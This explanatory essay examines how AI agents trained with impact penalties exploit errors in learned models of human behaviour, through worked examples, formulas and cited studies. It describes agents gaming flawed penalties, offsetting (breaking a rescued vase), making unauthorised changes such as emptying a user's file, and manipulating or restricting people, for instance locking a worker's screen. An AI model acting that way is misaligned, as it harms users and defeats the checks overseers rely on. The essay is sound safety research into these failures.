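# How AI agents can exploit errors in the human models used to measure their impact

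## Why would an impact penalty need a model of people?

An AI agent can change things nobody asked it to change while completing its task. AI safety researchers call these changes side effects. One proposed remedy is an impact penalty, which the designer subtracts from the agent's reward. The penalty grows with how much the agent changes the world compared with a baseline, usually the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. If people share the agent's surroundings, working out the baseline requires predicting what they would have done. That prediction will often come from a model learned from records of human behaviour, and any such model is wrong in places.

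*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a side effect. A user asks a coding agent to append one text file to another and renumber the lines, using a script that can run again without appending the same material twice. The agent merges the files correctly, then empties the source file so that a second run finds nothing to append. This meets the request but destroys the contents of a file the user never asked it to modify. Frontier agents completed an average of 95% of the benchmark's 150 tasks, but only 37% without the harm in question. The 37% doesn't show how agents would perform in ordinary work, because the tasks were ones on which weaker agents had already caused harm. The office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also contain deliberate traps, though milder ones. On those tasks, 11 language models made unauthorised changes in 12.8% of the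 runs that reached the goal, and in 4.1% once the researchers excluded ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked the user.

Both benchmarks catch side effects with checks written for each task, either a test for one particular harm or a list of permitted changes. Nobody can write such checks for everything an agent might disturb, and an impact penalty is appealing because it might work without them.

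### The formula

Most proposals fit a general form that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) set out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Slightly simplified, it is

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time step $t$, $b_t$ is the baseline state, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified, such as 50 points for reaching a goal. The deviation measure $d$ gives the difference between the actual state and the baseline as a number, and $\lambda$ sets how many points of reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

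Choosing $d$ is hard because every action rearranges atoms, and almost none of that matters. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggested describing the world by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and checking that the AI's presence barely alters their probabilities. Later measures are based on the agent's options instead. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. Attainable utility preservation measures how much the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals has changed. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises attainable utility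 preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ during operation.

The scale $\lambda$ is also hard to set. If it is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty hardly constrains it. One could start with a huge value and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction might take the agent straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. That works in a toy world, where the designers already know what good behaviour looks like.

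### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state, $b_t = s_0$, which the designer can record. It fails as soon as anything besides the agent changes the environment, as Krakovna and colleagues showed with a small gridworld that represents a sushi restaurant.

In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry diner, moving one square after each of the agent's actions. The diner eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and pushing the sushi off the belt on the way takes no extra steps. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent whose impact is measured against the starting state is penalised for the diner's meal. With this baseline, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty learned to push the sushi off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference,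 which was worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty.

(A cruder measure, which asks only how reachable the starting state still is, escaped the problem by accident. The starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was constant and influenced nothing.)

The inaction baseline fixes this. It is the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner also eats in that world, so the meal adds no penalty. In the sushi restaurant, agents scored close to the best possible with every penalty that used this baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) found the same in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* with a different measure, an extra reward for keeping future tasks achievable. Agents that estimated this reward with a neural network interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode without a baseline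 and 0.05 times with one.

The baseline of inaction since the start also has a flaw, called offsetting. Suppose an agent must rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. In the 2018 experiments, many of the agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put it back to break.

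The stepwise inaction baseline is instead the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing its work. This baseline remains a common choice, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for these reasons. But a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the agent isn't penalized for the break.

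Designers therefore add inaction rollouts. A rollout is a simulated future, produced by applying a model step by step. One rollout begins from the state after the agent's action and another from the baseline state, with the agent idle in both, and the penalty compares the two futures: the action branch and the baseline branch. For measures based on options, Krakovna and colleagues (2018) write this as

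$$d = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(\bar V_x(b_t) - \bar V_x(s_t)\big), \qquad \bar V_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k V_x(s^{(k)})$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the state $k$ steps after $s$ with the agent idle, $V_x$ is how well the agent could achieve goal $x$ from there, and $w_x$ is the weight on that goal. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The function $f$ either takes the absolute difference or counts only losses.

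Which inaction baseline is better remains in dispute. An agent might open the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent once, when it opens the door, and then gives it no reason to close it. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), therefore prefers the baseline of inaction since the start, with a task reward that continues while the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no finished state, and that continuing rewards give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Both baselines require somebody to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing.

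### Predicting what people would have done

Predicting the results of inaction was easy in the sushi restaurant, because the diner is only code and Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment. In the 2020 experiments, the agent instead relied on its own experience of standing still. Where it had never stood still, the method assumed that nothing would change, which around real people would mean assuming that they do nothing.

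In a calendar task from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a user asks an assistant to move a review meeting to 11am. The event includes outside partners, and the trap is to send them rescheduling invitations that the user never requested. The impact of those invitations depends on what the partners do when they receive them and what they would have done otherwise, and the calendar software contains neither piece of information. Even a baseline in which nobody ever switches the AI on depends on people because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, builders whose AI failed to start would probably just try again.

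Waiting to see what people do is not enough to measure an action's impact on them. Statisticians write $Y_t(a)$ for the outcome that would follow if action $a$ were taken at time $t$, and call these potential outcomes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the observed outcome as $Y_t(A_t)$, where $A_t$ is the action actually taken. Once the invitations are out, what the partners would have done without them cannot be observed. Randomly keeping the agent idle can reveal averages over many cases, but not the missing outcome in any one of them. Inaction rollouts add a further difficulty, because the action branch supposes that the agent acts once and then stops. As soon as the agent takes another step, that future goes unobserved too.

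An impact penalty needs a predictor. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) list three things any low-impact agent requires: a prediction model, a default world and a measure of impact. They note that the same imperfect model computes both the baseline and the deviation from it, and that they found little research on the consequences.

The simplest way to build the human part of that predictor is behaviour cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents as ordinary supervised learning. An engineer collects records of what people did in various situations, picks a type of model, often a neural network, and picks a loss function that scores its mistakes. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss. When people choose from a fixed list of actions, the standard loss is

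$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where the sum runs over recorded pairs of a situation $s$ and a human action $a$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model assigns to that action. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to what people really did.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained models like this on people playing a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They used about 16 recorded games for each kitchen layout. Each model took a description of the kitchen and assigned probabilities to six possible actions. The researchers put the model into the game as the second cook and treated its choices as part of how the kitchen works. The models sometimes got stuck repeating one move, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck model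 act at random.

A designer could compute an impact penalty in much the same way. The human model gives a probability for each human action in the current state. The simulation samples one of these actions, combines it with the agent's action to get the next state, and feeds that state back to the model. The simulation runs once for the action branch and once for the baseline branch, and $d$ compares the results to give the estimated impact. The true impact is what the same calculation would give with real people's behaviour in place of the model's predictions.

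The model is trained on situations from the records, but in a rollout its inputs are situations that its own earlier predictions created. *Flow-ERD* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, describes how errors compound as a result. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a small deviation leads to a state that the recorded people rarely visited, where the model is less accurate, so the next deviation is larger. Such a mismatch between training and use is called distribution shift.

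### Wrong standard, wrong prediction, exploited prediction

A penalty built this way can also go wrong because the baseline is the wrong standard. An agent driving on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues (2018) observe that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy, while Krakovna and colleagues (2020) hold that it should represent only what happens by default, to filter out events the agent did not cause. A better human model would not help here, because it would only make the comparison with the crash more accurate.

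The human model may also merely be inaccurate. Suppose the calendar assistant's model comes from records of office staff who don't mind when meetings are moved, and it predicts that outside partners will react the same way, but they will actually rebook flights. The estimated impact of contacting partners is then too low. If the assistant seldom has reason to contact them, the error does little damage. In other cases the model may overestimate the impact, which Naiff and Goel consider the more tolerable mistake because it makes the agent too cautious and less useful.

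Exploitation begins when the assistant is trained against the flawed penalty, because training reinforces whichever behaviour earns the most reward after the penalty is deducted. Pestering the partners to settle the meeting quickly earns the full task reward and almost no penalty, so the assistant does it more. The model is no less accurate than before, but the assistant's behaviour has shifted towards actions whose impact the model misjudges. Raising $\lambda$ does little to help, because any multiple of an estimated impact of zero is still zero.

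An agent exploits a model error when it scores well because the model is wrong, even if it doesn't intend to and has no representation of the error. The sushi agents were tabular Q-learners, which keep a table of numbers for states and actions and update it by trial and error. They had no concept of a diner or of a badly chosen baseline, but they still took the sushi. A more capable agent might work out which effects its penalty misses and plan accordingly, and Krakovna and colleagues (2020) expect more capable systems to be better at finding loopholes. Naiff and Goel also worry that an agent might tamper with its own world model until the model predicts low impact, but an agent can exploit a model's errors without changing the model.

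## How can a wrong prediction make a large impact look small?

Ana, an invented safety officer, reviews 20 safety reports a week. Her company gives her an AI assistant and trains it with an impact penalty. The penalty is one point ($\lambda = 1$) for each weekly review more or fewer than in the baseline, where the assistant does nothing. The assistant can follow one of two plans.

Under plan A, the agent handles Ana's messages, for a task reward of 10. She no longer sees a few questions that she would have had to go back to a report to answer, so she reviews 18 reports a week. Under plan B, the agent switches on a feature that summarises every incoming report, for a task reward of 14, because managers like getting the gist within minutes. But Ana comes to rely on the summaries too, and soon she reviews only 5 reports a week. The true scores are 10 − 2 = 8 for plan A and 14 − 15 = −1 for plan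 B, so plan B is slightly worse than doing nothing.

Training uses the estimated impact, though, and the human model behind that estimate was trained on records from before the summaries existed, when the only way to find out what was in a report was to open it. The model correctly predicts 18 reviews under plan A but wrongly predicts 19 under plan B.

| | Task reward | True reviews | True score | Predicted reviews | Estimated score |
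|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (messages) | 10 | 18 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Plan B (summaries) | 14 | 5 | −1 | 19 | 13 |

The assistant picks plan B. A smaller error would have led to the same choice, since plan B ranks above plan A whenever the model predicts more than 14 reviews.

A higher $\lambda$ makes things worse here. With the true impacts, plan A wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 4/13, or about 0.31. With the estimated impacts, plan B scores $14 - \lambda$ and plan A scores $10 - 2\lambda$, so plan B leads by $4 + \lambda$, a lead that grows with $\lambda$. For any $\lambda$ between 5 and 14, plan A scores below zero and plan B above it. A designer who raised $\lambda$ that far out of caution would rule out the nearly harmless plan and keep the harmful one.

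### Three routes to a low estimate

An impact estimate is a difference between two predictions, so what matters is how their errors combine. Let $a$ and $b$ be Ana's true weekly reviews in the action branch and the baseline branch, and let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the model's errors, prediction minus truth. The estimated impact is then

$$\hat d = \big|(b - a) + (e_b - e_a)\big|$$

If the model overstates Ana's reviews by 3 in both branches, the errors cancel and the impact estimate is exact. If it overstates them in the action branch or understates them in the baseline branch, the estimate shrinks. Errors have the same effects on measures based on the agent's options, where each goal contributes one difference between the branches.

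A model can therefore predict behaviour fairly well and still predict impact poorly. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small language models answer as the 59,508 participants in a 62-country experiment on 11 ways of influencing climate attitudes and behaviour. The effect of an intervention is the difference between responses with it and without it, the same kind of quantity as $\hat d$. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points, only slightly worse than two simple regression models at 23.0 and 23.7. Their predictions of the effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice as much as the regressions' predictions.

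Li and Ji then looked for better prompts, judging them only on participants who had received no intervention. A designer whose records predate the agent has a similar limitation. The prompt that brought the simulated answers closest to the real ones supplied examples from similar respondents. It also increased the error in the estimated effect of the intervention in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. This shows that tuning a human model on ordinary behaviour can make its estimates of impact worse. It doesn't show that impact estimates are usually too low, because the models are old and their errors ran in both directions.

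**The model fails to predict the reaction.** This happened in Ana's case. The baseline prediction of 20 is right, and the whole error of 14 reviews is in the action branch.

Something similar has happened to web publishers. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't, and they didn't make up for this by searching more. A model trained only on browsing from before the summaries existed would presumably have predicted the higher figure whether or not people saw summaries, and so put the impact at about zero. Asking people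 might not have exposed the error, because both groups rated their search experience about the same in a survey afterwards.

Ana's company could replace its old model with a large language model, whose training data at least includes descriptions of people who skim summaries. The evidence on whether that would fix the problem is mixed. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) simulated an experiment in which researchers told Americans that 79% of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulated each of the roughly 4,000 respondents, using that person's earlier answers. The real respondents' beliefs about what other people think and do moved by 0.351 standard deviations, while the simulated respondents' beliefs moved by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. All five models that answered these questions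 produced a smaller shift than the real respondents showed.

Sonnet got the pattern of reactions about right. In its predictions, people who had underestimated support by more also changed their beliefs by more, at nearly the human rate. But the predicted reactions were too small overall, and an impact penalty is based on their size.

Ordinary validation can miss this kind of error. Shao and colleagues also reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. GPT-4 passed a test of agreement with the human effect, to within 0.2 standard deviations, on 58 of them. A dummy that always predicted no effect passed on 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. GPT-4's predictions did reflect the interventions, since it passed on 16 comparisons where the dummy failed, about ten times as many as noise would explain. But many real effects are small, so a human model that predicts no reaction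 to anything will pass many tests built from them. An impact penalty that used such a model would not penalise any effect that depends on how people react.

**The model gets the baseline wrong.** Suppose the model correctly predicts that Ana will review 5 reports with summaries, but wrongly predicts that she would have dropped to 6 without them. It may have learned from other offices where reviewing collapsed after a reorganisation, and Ana's office has just had one. The estimated impact of plan B is again 1, and its estimated score is again 13.

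This error also changes plan A's score, because both plans share the baseline. Ana's 18 reviews under plan A are 12 away from the predicted 6, so plan A scores 10 − 12 = −2. The penalty is therefore larger for plan A, which barely changes her work, than for plan B, and it rewards the assistant for causing a collapse that would not otherwise have occurred. If the penalty counts only losses, as relative reachability does, it does not penalize plan A for exceeding the prediction. But then any baseline prediction of 5 or below, however wrong, gives plan B an estimated impact of zero.

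A second experiment that Shao and colleagues rebuilt shows how a baseline can squeeze an estimate. Groups of five people had to pool 30 facts that were scattered among them, and an AI facilitator raised the number they brought up by 2.9. With Sonnet playing all five members, the facilitator added only 1.02. But the simulated groups had already brought up 27.24 facts on average without any help, which left room for an increase of at most 2.76. However well Sonnet had simulated the reaction to the facilitator, the average effect could not have reached the human one. (The human figure is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.31 to 4.49.)

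**The model predicts the same average in both branches.** Suppose Ana's company merges with a competitor, and her team, her software and the reports themselves all change at once. Nothing in the model's records resembles the new office, with or without summaries. If the model then predicts 12 reviews in both branches, the average for everyone in its records, the estimated impact of plan B is zero and the plan gets the full score of 14. The estimated impact of almost anything else the assistant might do to Ana would also be zero.

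Neural networks often behave like this. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. As the inputs became less like those in training, the predictions tended to move towards a constant, close to the best answer a network could give without seeing its input. For a model trained by behaviour cloning with the loss in the previous section, that constant would be the overall frequency of each action in the records.

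Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a trained network's later layers respond mainly to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the fixed terms added at each layer dominate the output. They report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered to fool the network. They didn't test models of human behaviour, so applying the result to Ana is an inference.

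Comparing whole distributions instead of single numbers would not help. Lindner and colleagues suggest measuring impact as the divergence between the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, which should make the measure less sensitive to chance events. But if the model gives the same distribution in both cases, the divergence is zero, even if that distribution is so wide that it gives almost no information about the outcome.

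Kang and colleagues use the drift to make classifiers cautious. They give a classifier 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −4 for a wrong answer, so that its constant fallback is to abstain. A cautious fallback inside the human model would not help an impact penalty, because subtracting one branch's prediction from the other's removes whatever the two share. The fallback would have to be in a model that predicts the difference between the branches directly, with a large impact as the default.

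The assistant might also create the unfamiliar situation. This helps it little if the baseline is inaction since the start, because the baseline branch stays in the familiar office. With the stepwise baseline, both branches begin in the unfamiliar situation. The assistant incurs a penalty once, when it enters that situation and the model's prediction for Ana drops from 20 to 12, and nothing it does to her afterwards adds to the penalty. If the average in the records were 19, the penalty would be only one point.

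| | Predicted baseline | Predicted reviews under plan B | Estimated impact | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 20 | 5 | 15 | −1 |
| Missed reaction | 20 | 19 | 1 | 13 |
| Wrong baseline | 6 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| Same average in both | 12 | 12 | 0 | 14 |

### Observing the outcome instead of predicting it

The company could wait until the end of the week, count Ana's reviews and compare the count with a predicted baseline. The error in the action branch is then zero, so a reaction the model missed can no longer make the impact look small. Plan B gets its true score of −1 the first time the assistant tries it, and further training will steer the assistant away from it.

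A wrong baseline is as harmful as before, because the observed 5 reviews are still only 1 away from the predicted 6. Falling back on an average now produces another kind of wrong baseline. With a predicted baseline of 12, the estimated impact of plan B is 7, which is too low but no longer zero. In this example, that still misleads the assistant, because plan B scores 14 − 7 = 7, while plan A, with 18 observed reviews, scores 10 − 6 = 4.

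The remaining prediction is harder with some baselines than others. Krakovna, commenting as Vika on her 2020 post, points out that predicting the results of inaction takes only a partial model of the environment, covering what happens in each state when the agent does nothing. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the model has to predict how people behave when the agent has never influenced them. Records from before the assistant arrived show this. With the stepwise baseline, the model has to predict how Ana would behave this week if the assistant paused after months of helping her, and those records contain no examples of that.

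Observation can also come too late. The agent is penalized only after Ana has neglected 15 reports, and the penalty doesn't cover effects that take years to appear, such as Ana forgetting how to spot a dangerous fault. Penalizing the agent for these effects in advance requires a rollout of the action branch, which includes predicting how she will react.

The usual rollout leaves the agent idle after one action, which Lindner and colleagues compare to letting an agent jump without letting it plan its landing. Plan B avoids this problem because the summaries keep running once the assistant has switched them on. If the assistant had to write each summary itself, the rollout would contain only one, and even a perfect human model would predict that Ana soon goes back to reading reports. Lindner and colleagues propose rolling out the agent's actual policy instead. According to Krakovna's comment,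 comparing such a rollout with inaction requires a complete model of the environment. In Ana's office, that model would have to include her reactions to an assistant that keeps acting, and the old records are least useful for predicting those.

### Acting through people

All of these failures require the model to be wrong. Alex Turner's *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018) describes a loophole that remains even when the agent predicts people perfectly. It comes from deciding who is responsible for what people do in response to the agent.

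If the penalty covers all of it, the agent has a reason to control people's reactions. Turner calls an agent clingy if it prevents other people's effects as well as its own. One reader of his post described an AI that develops a cure for cancer and keeps it secret, because cured patients would count as a side effect. In Ana's office, the assistant could switch on the summaries and also lock her screen each week until she had opened 18 reports. With a perfect human model, this plan scores 14 − 2 = 12, well above plan A.

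Turner's remedy is to take human reactions out of the comparison. Let $\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ be the set of effects that follow when the human behaves according to $\pi_H$ and the machine according to $\pi_M$, let $\varnothing$ stand for the machine doing nothing, and let $\pi_H|\pi_M$ be what the human does after seeing the machine carry out its plan. In its simplest form, the machine pays for the effects in

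$$\text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M,\ \pi_M) \setminus \text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M,\ \varnothing)$$

where the backslash means "but not in". The human reacts in both branches as though the machine had acted, so the reaction drops out. The machine still pays for anything that only its own actions can explain.

This fails when a reaction depends physically on what the machine did. If the machine pushes a vase within a person's reach and the person chooses to smash it, the vase survives in the branch where the machine is idle, so the machine is penalized for the person's choice. Turner's final version therefore compares, at each turn, carrying out the plan up to that turn with stopping one turn earlier, and it penalizes only effects that also occur when the whole plan runs. The last condition avoids penalizing a machine that pushes a vase off a table in order to catch it.

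Turner concludes that this solves clinginess but makes the penalty useless wherever the machine can manipulate people, because it can get them to do harmful things for it. For example, it might threaten someone with a large loss unless they carry out its plan. Ana's assistant doesn't need a threat. Under the formula above, Ana reviews 5 reports in both branches, so plan B has an impact of zero. The result is also zero when a model falls back on an average, but here every prediction is correct, so better data on Ana wouldn't change it.

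Turner presents this as a trade-off between two assumptions. If the agent is responsible for everything that follows from its actions, it gains from restricting people. If people are responsible for their own choices, the penalty is calculated as if they were incorruptible. He doubts that there is a concise solution, because it would have to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for their own reasons after the agent acts.

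Krakovna replied in the comments that an incentive to channel effects through people could be very bad. She was less worried about penalizing the agent for human reactions. Keeping people from doing anything is a large effect too, she argued, so the penalty might instead discourage the agent from unduly influencing them, which would be good. Turner answered that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to offset its own actions. Krakovna's argument works if the deviation measure registers the locked screen as an impact on Ana, but the measure in this example counts only reviews.

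Krakovna and Turner returned to the question in a later discussion of attainable utility preservation. By then the stepwise baseline was used with rollouts, and Krakovna noted that this combination penalizes the agent for human reactions once, when it acts. After that, the reactions are part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to suppress them. Before acting, it has a reason to prefer actions that lead people to change less, which she considered desirable. Turner agreed that a reasonable person would apply the rule well, but worried that an agent might constrain people's reactions in advance as much as it could. For example, it could lock Ana's screen at the moment the summaries go live.

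Penalizing an agent for predicted reactions makes the measure depend on a good model again. Krakovna had already pointed out a problem with that dependence in a comment on whitelisting, an earlier proposal of Turner's that penalizes the agent for any change to an object unless the change is on an approved list. Moving a vase onto a conveyor belt is fine in a vase factory but breaks the vase elsewhere, so the list works only if somebody supplies accurate information about cause and effect. Krakovna wrote that the agent would not be penalized for butterfly effects that are hard to model, and would therefore gain by routing its impact through them. Turner conceded that modelling such effects is a lot to ask, and said he had first wanted to see what a solution without practical limits would look like.

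Her remark applies especially to human reactions, which are among the hardest effects to model. If the penalty ignores human reactions, the assistant can act through Ana in any way without being penalized for it. Penalizing predicted reactions limits this, but the assistant can still act through her wherever the model fails to predict what she will do.

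## Why does optimisation find the errors instead of averaging them out?

If a human model overestimates an agent's impact as often as it underestimates it, the errors cancel in the average over all the plans the agent considers. But the agent carries out only one of those plans, and the penalty pushes it towards plans with low estimates, many of which are low because they are wrong.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for managers who rank investments by estimated value and pick the top one. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, the estimate for the chosen investment will tend to be too high. If three investments are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the manager expects a gain and on average gets nothing. A comment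 on *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, compares this with bids for a contract, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

An impact penalty favours plans with low estimated impact. Suppose that every plan has a true impact of 1.0 and that the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest estimate then averages about 0.69 among 10 plans, 0.50 among 100 and 0.35 among 1,000. The average of all 1,000 estimates would typically be within 0.01 of the truth. Searching more plans therefore makes the lowest estimate less accurate, even though the model hasn't changed.

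In this example the agent loses nothing by trusting the estimates, because all the plans are equally harmful. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the error in the winner's estimate from regret, the value lost by not choosing the truly best option. Regret appears once the plans differ in true impact. Suppose the agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate from 10 plans with a true impact of 1.0 and 1,000 plans with a true impact of 1.3. The lowest estimate averages 0.69 in the first group and 0.65 in the second, and the agent picks a plan from the more harmful group about 63% of the time, because the larger group has more chances of a large underestimate.

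The curse weakens when real differences are large compared with the errors. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for three investments of unequal value. If the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the chosen investment's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the manager picks the best investment 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

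### Correlated errors and heavy tails

Errors that all plans share do not affect which plan looks best. If the errors in the example have a correlation of 0.75, the lowest of 100 estimates averages 0.75 instead of 0.50. Shared errors still distort the comparison with doing nothing, which has an impact of zero by definition. If the model underestimates every plan's impact equally, the agent may act when it should have done nothing.

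A human model is more likely to make the same error across similar plans than across all plans. A model that misses how people react to automatic summaries, as in Ana's office, will underestimate the impact of every plan that involves them. Optimisation then favours all of these plans, and trying more of them doesn't average the error away.

Rare but very large errors are worse. Suppose the model is right about 99 plans in 100 and wrongly estimates zero impact for the other one. Its average error is only 0.01. But an agent that searches 100 plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one such error, and an agent that searches 1,000 is almost certain to. With the normal errors above, an estimate of zero or less would occur about once in 3.5 million plans.

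Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. They write the measured score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error, and ask what true value to expect when the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and $V$ has no upper limit. If large errors become rare fast enough, as they do in a normal distribution, the expected true value keeps rising with $t$. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much less rare, and the true value is not, then

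$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

In this case, selecting strongly for high scores gains no more true value than choosing at random, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error.

Over-optimising a measure can also harm the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish these cases from ones where over-optimising is merely useless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent. In one of its examples, large errors tend to accompany low true values, and pushing the measure up drives the true value towards zero.

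It is unclear which case applies to impact penalties. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score text written by language models, and found mostly light tails, but errors about human behaviour may be distributed differently. The independence assumption almost certainly fails because an estimated impact cannot fall below zero. The model can underestimate a plan's impact by at most 1 if the true impact is 1, but by up to 100 if the true impact is 100. The most harmful plans can therefore be underestimated the most. However, a plan's score can never exceed its task reward, so the limit of an infinitely high score does not literally apply when task rewards are bounded.

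### Why a larger λ doesn't cure the problem

Let $r$ be a plan's task reward, $d$ its true impact and $e$ the error in the estimate. The agent maximises

$$r - \lambda(d + e) = r - \lambda d - \lambda e$$

Raising $\lambda$ multiplies the error along with the impact, and the task reward counts for less against both.

The 100 plans from the earlier example still have a true impact of 1.0, but their task rewards now vary independently of the errors, with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives averages for the plan the agent chooses.

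| λ | Task reward above the average plan | Estimated impact | True impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.46 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The agent has given up most of its task reward without reducing its true impact, but a designer who saw only the estimates would conclude that the higher penalty was working.

A higher $\lambda$ does reduce true impact when true impacts differ between plans. If they vary normally around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same as the errors, then with a very large $\lambda$ the chosen plan has an average estimated impact of 0.29 and an average true impact of 0.65. Half of the apparent reduction from 1.0 is therefore error. This share is the same at every value of $\lambda$, because it depends only on how much the true impacts vary compared with the errors.

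### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true value before anyone has seen the estimate. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the corrected estimate is

$$\tilde d = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\hat d - m)$$

where $m$ and $\tau$ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. In the last example the fraction is one half, so an estimate of 0.29 moves halfway back to 1.0. The result is 0.65, the plan's true impact on average. *SAGE* (2026), a system in which AI agents search for better prompts, uses the same formula to correct its measured gain of 29.4%, because it picked the best-looking prompt in each cycle and counted that prompt's measured improvement as real.

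If all the errors are equally large, this correction leaves the order of the estimated impacts unchanged. It halves the differences between penalties, which affects the choice among plans exactly as halving $\lambda$ would. So when an impact estimate is noisy, a designer who wants the best trade-off between reward and true impact should give differences in the estimate less weight. (The corrected estimate for the winner is higher, however, so the agent will more often choose to do nothing.)

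Shrinking can reorder the plans when some estimates are less reliable than others. With the same prior, an estimate of 0.8 with an error of 0.05 becomes 0.81, while an estimate of 0.4 with an error of 0.6 becomes 0.94, so the plan that looked much better now looks worse. A designer would want this in situations the human model has never seen, but it requires knowing how large the model's errors are there. One reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post that recommends shrinking, objected that the method still depends on prior knowledge of the uncertainty and might only mask old mistakes.

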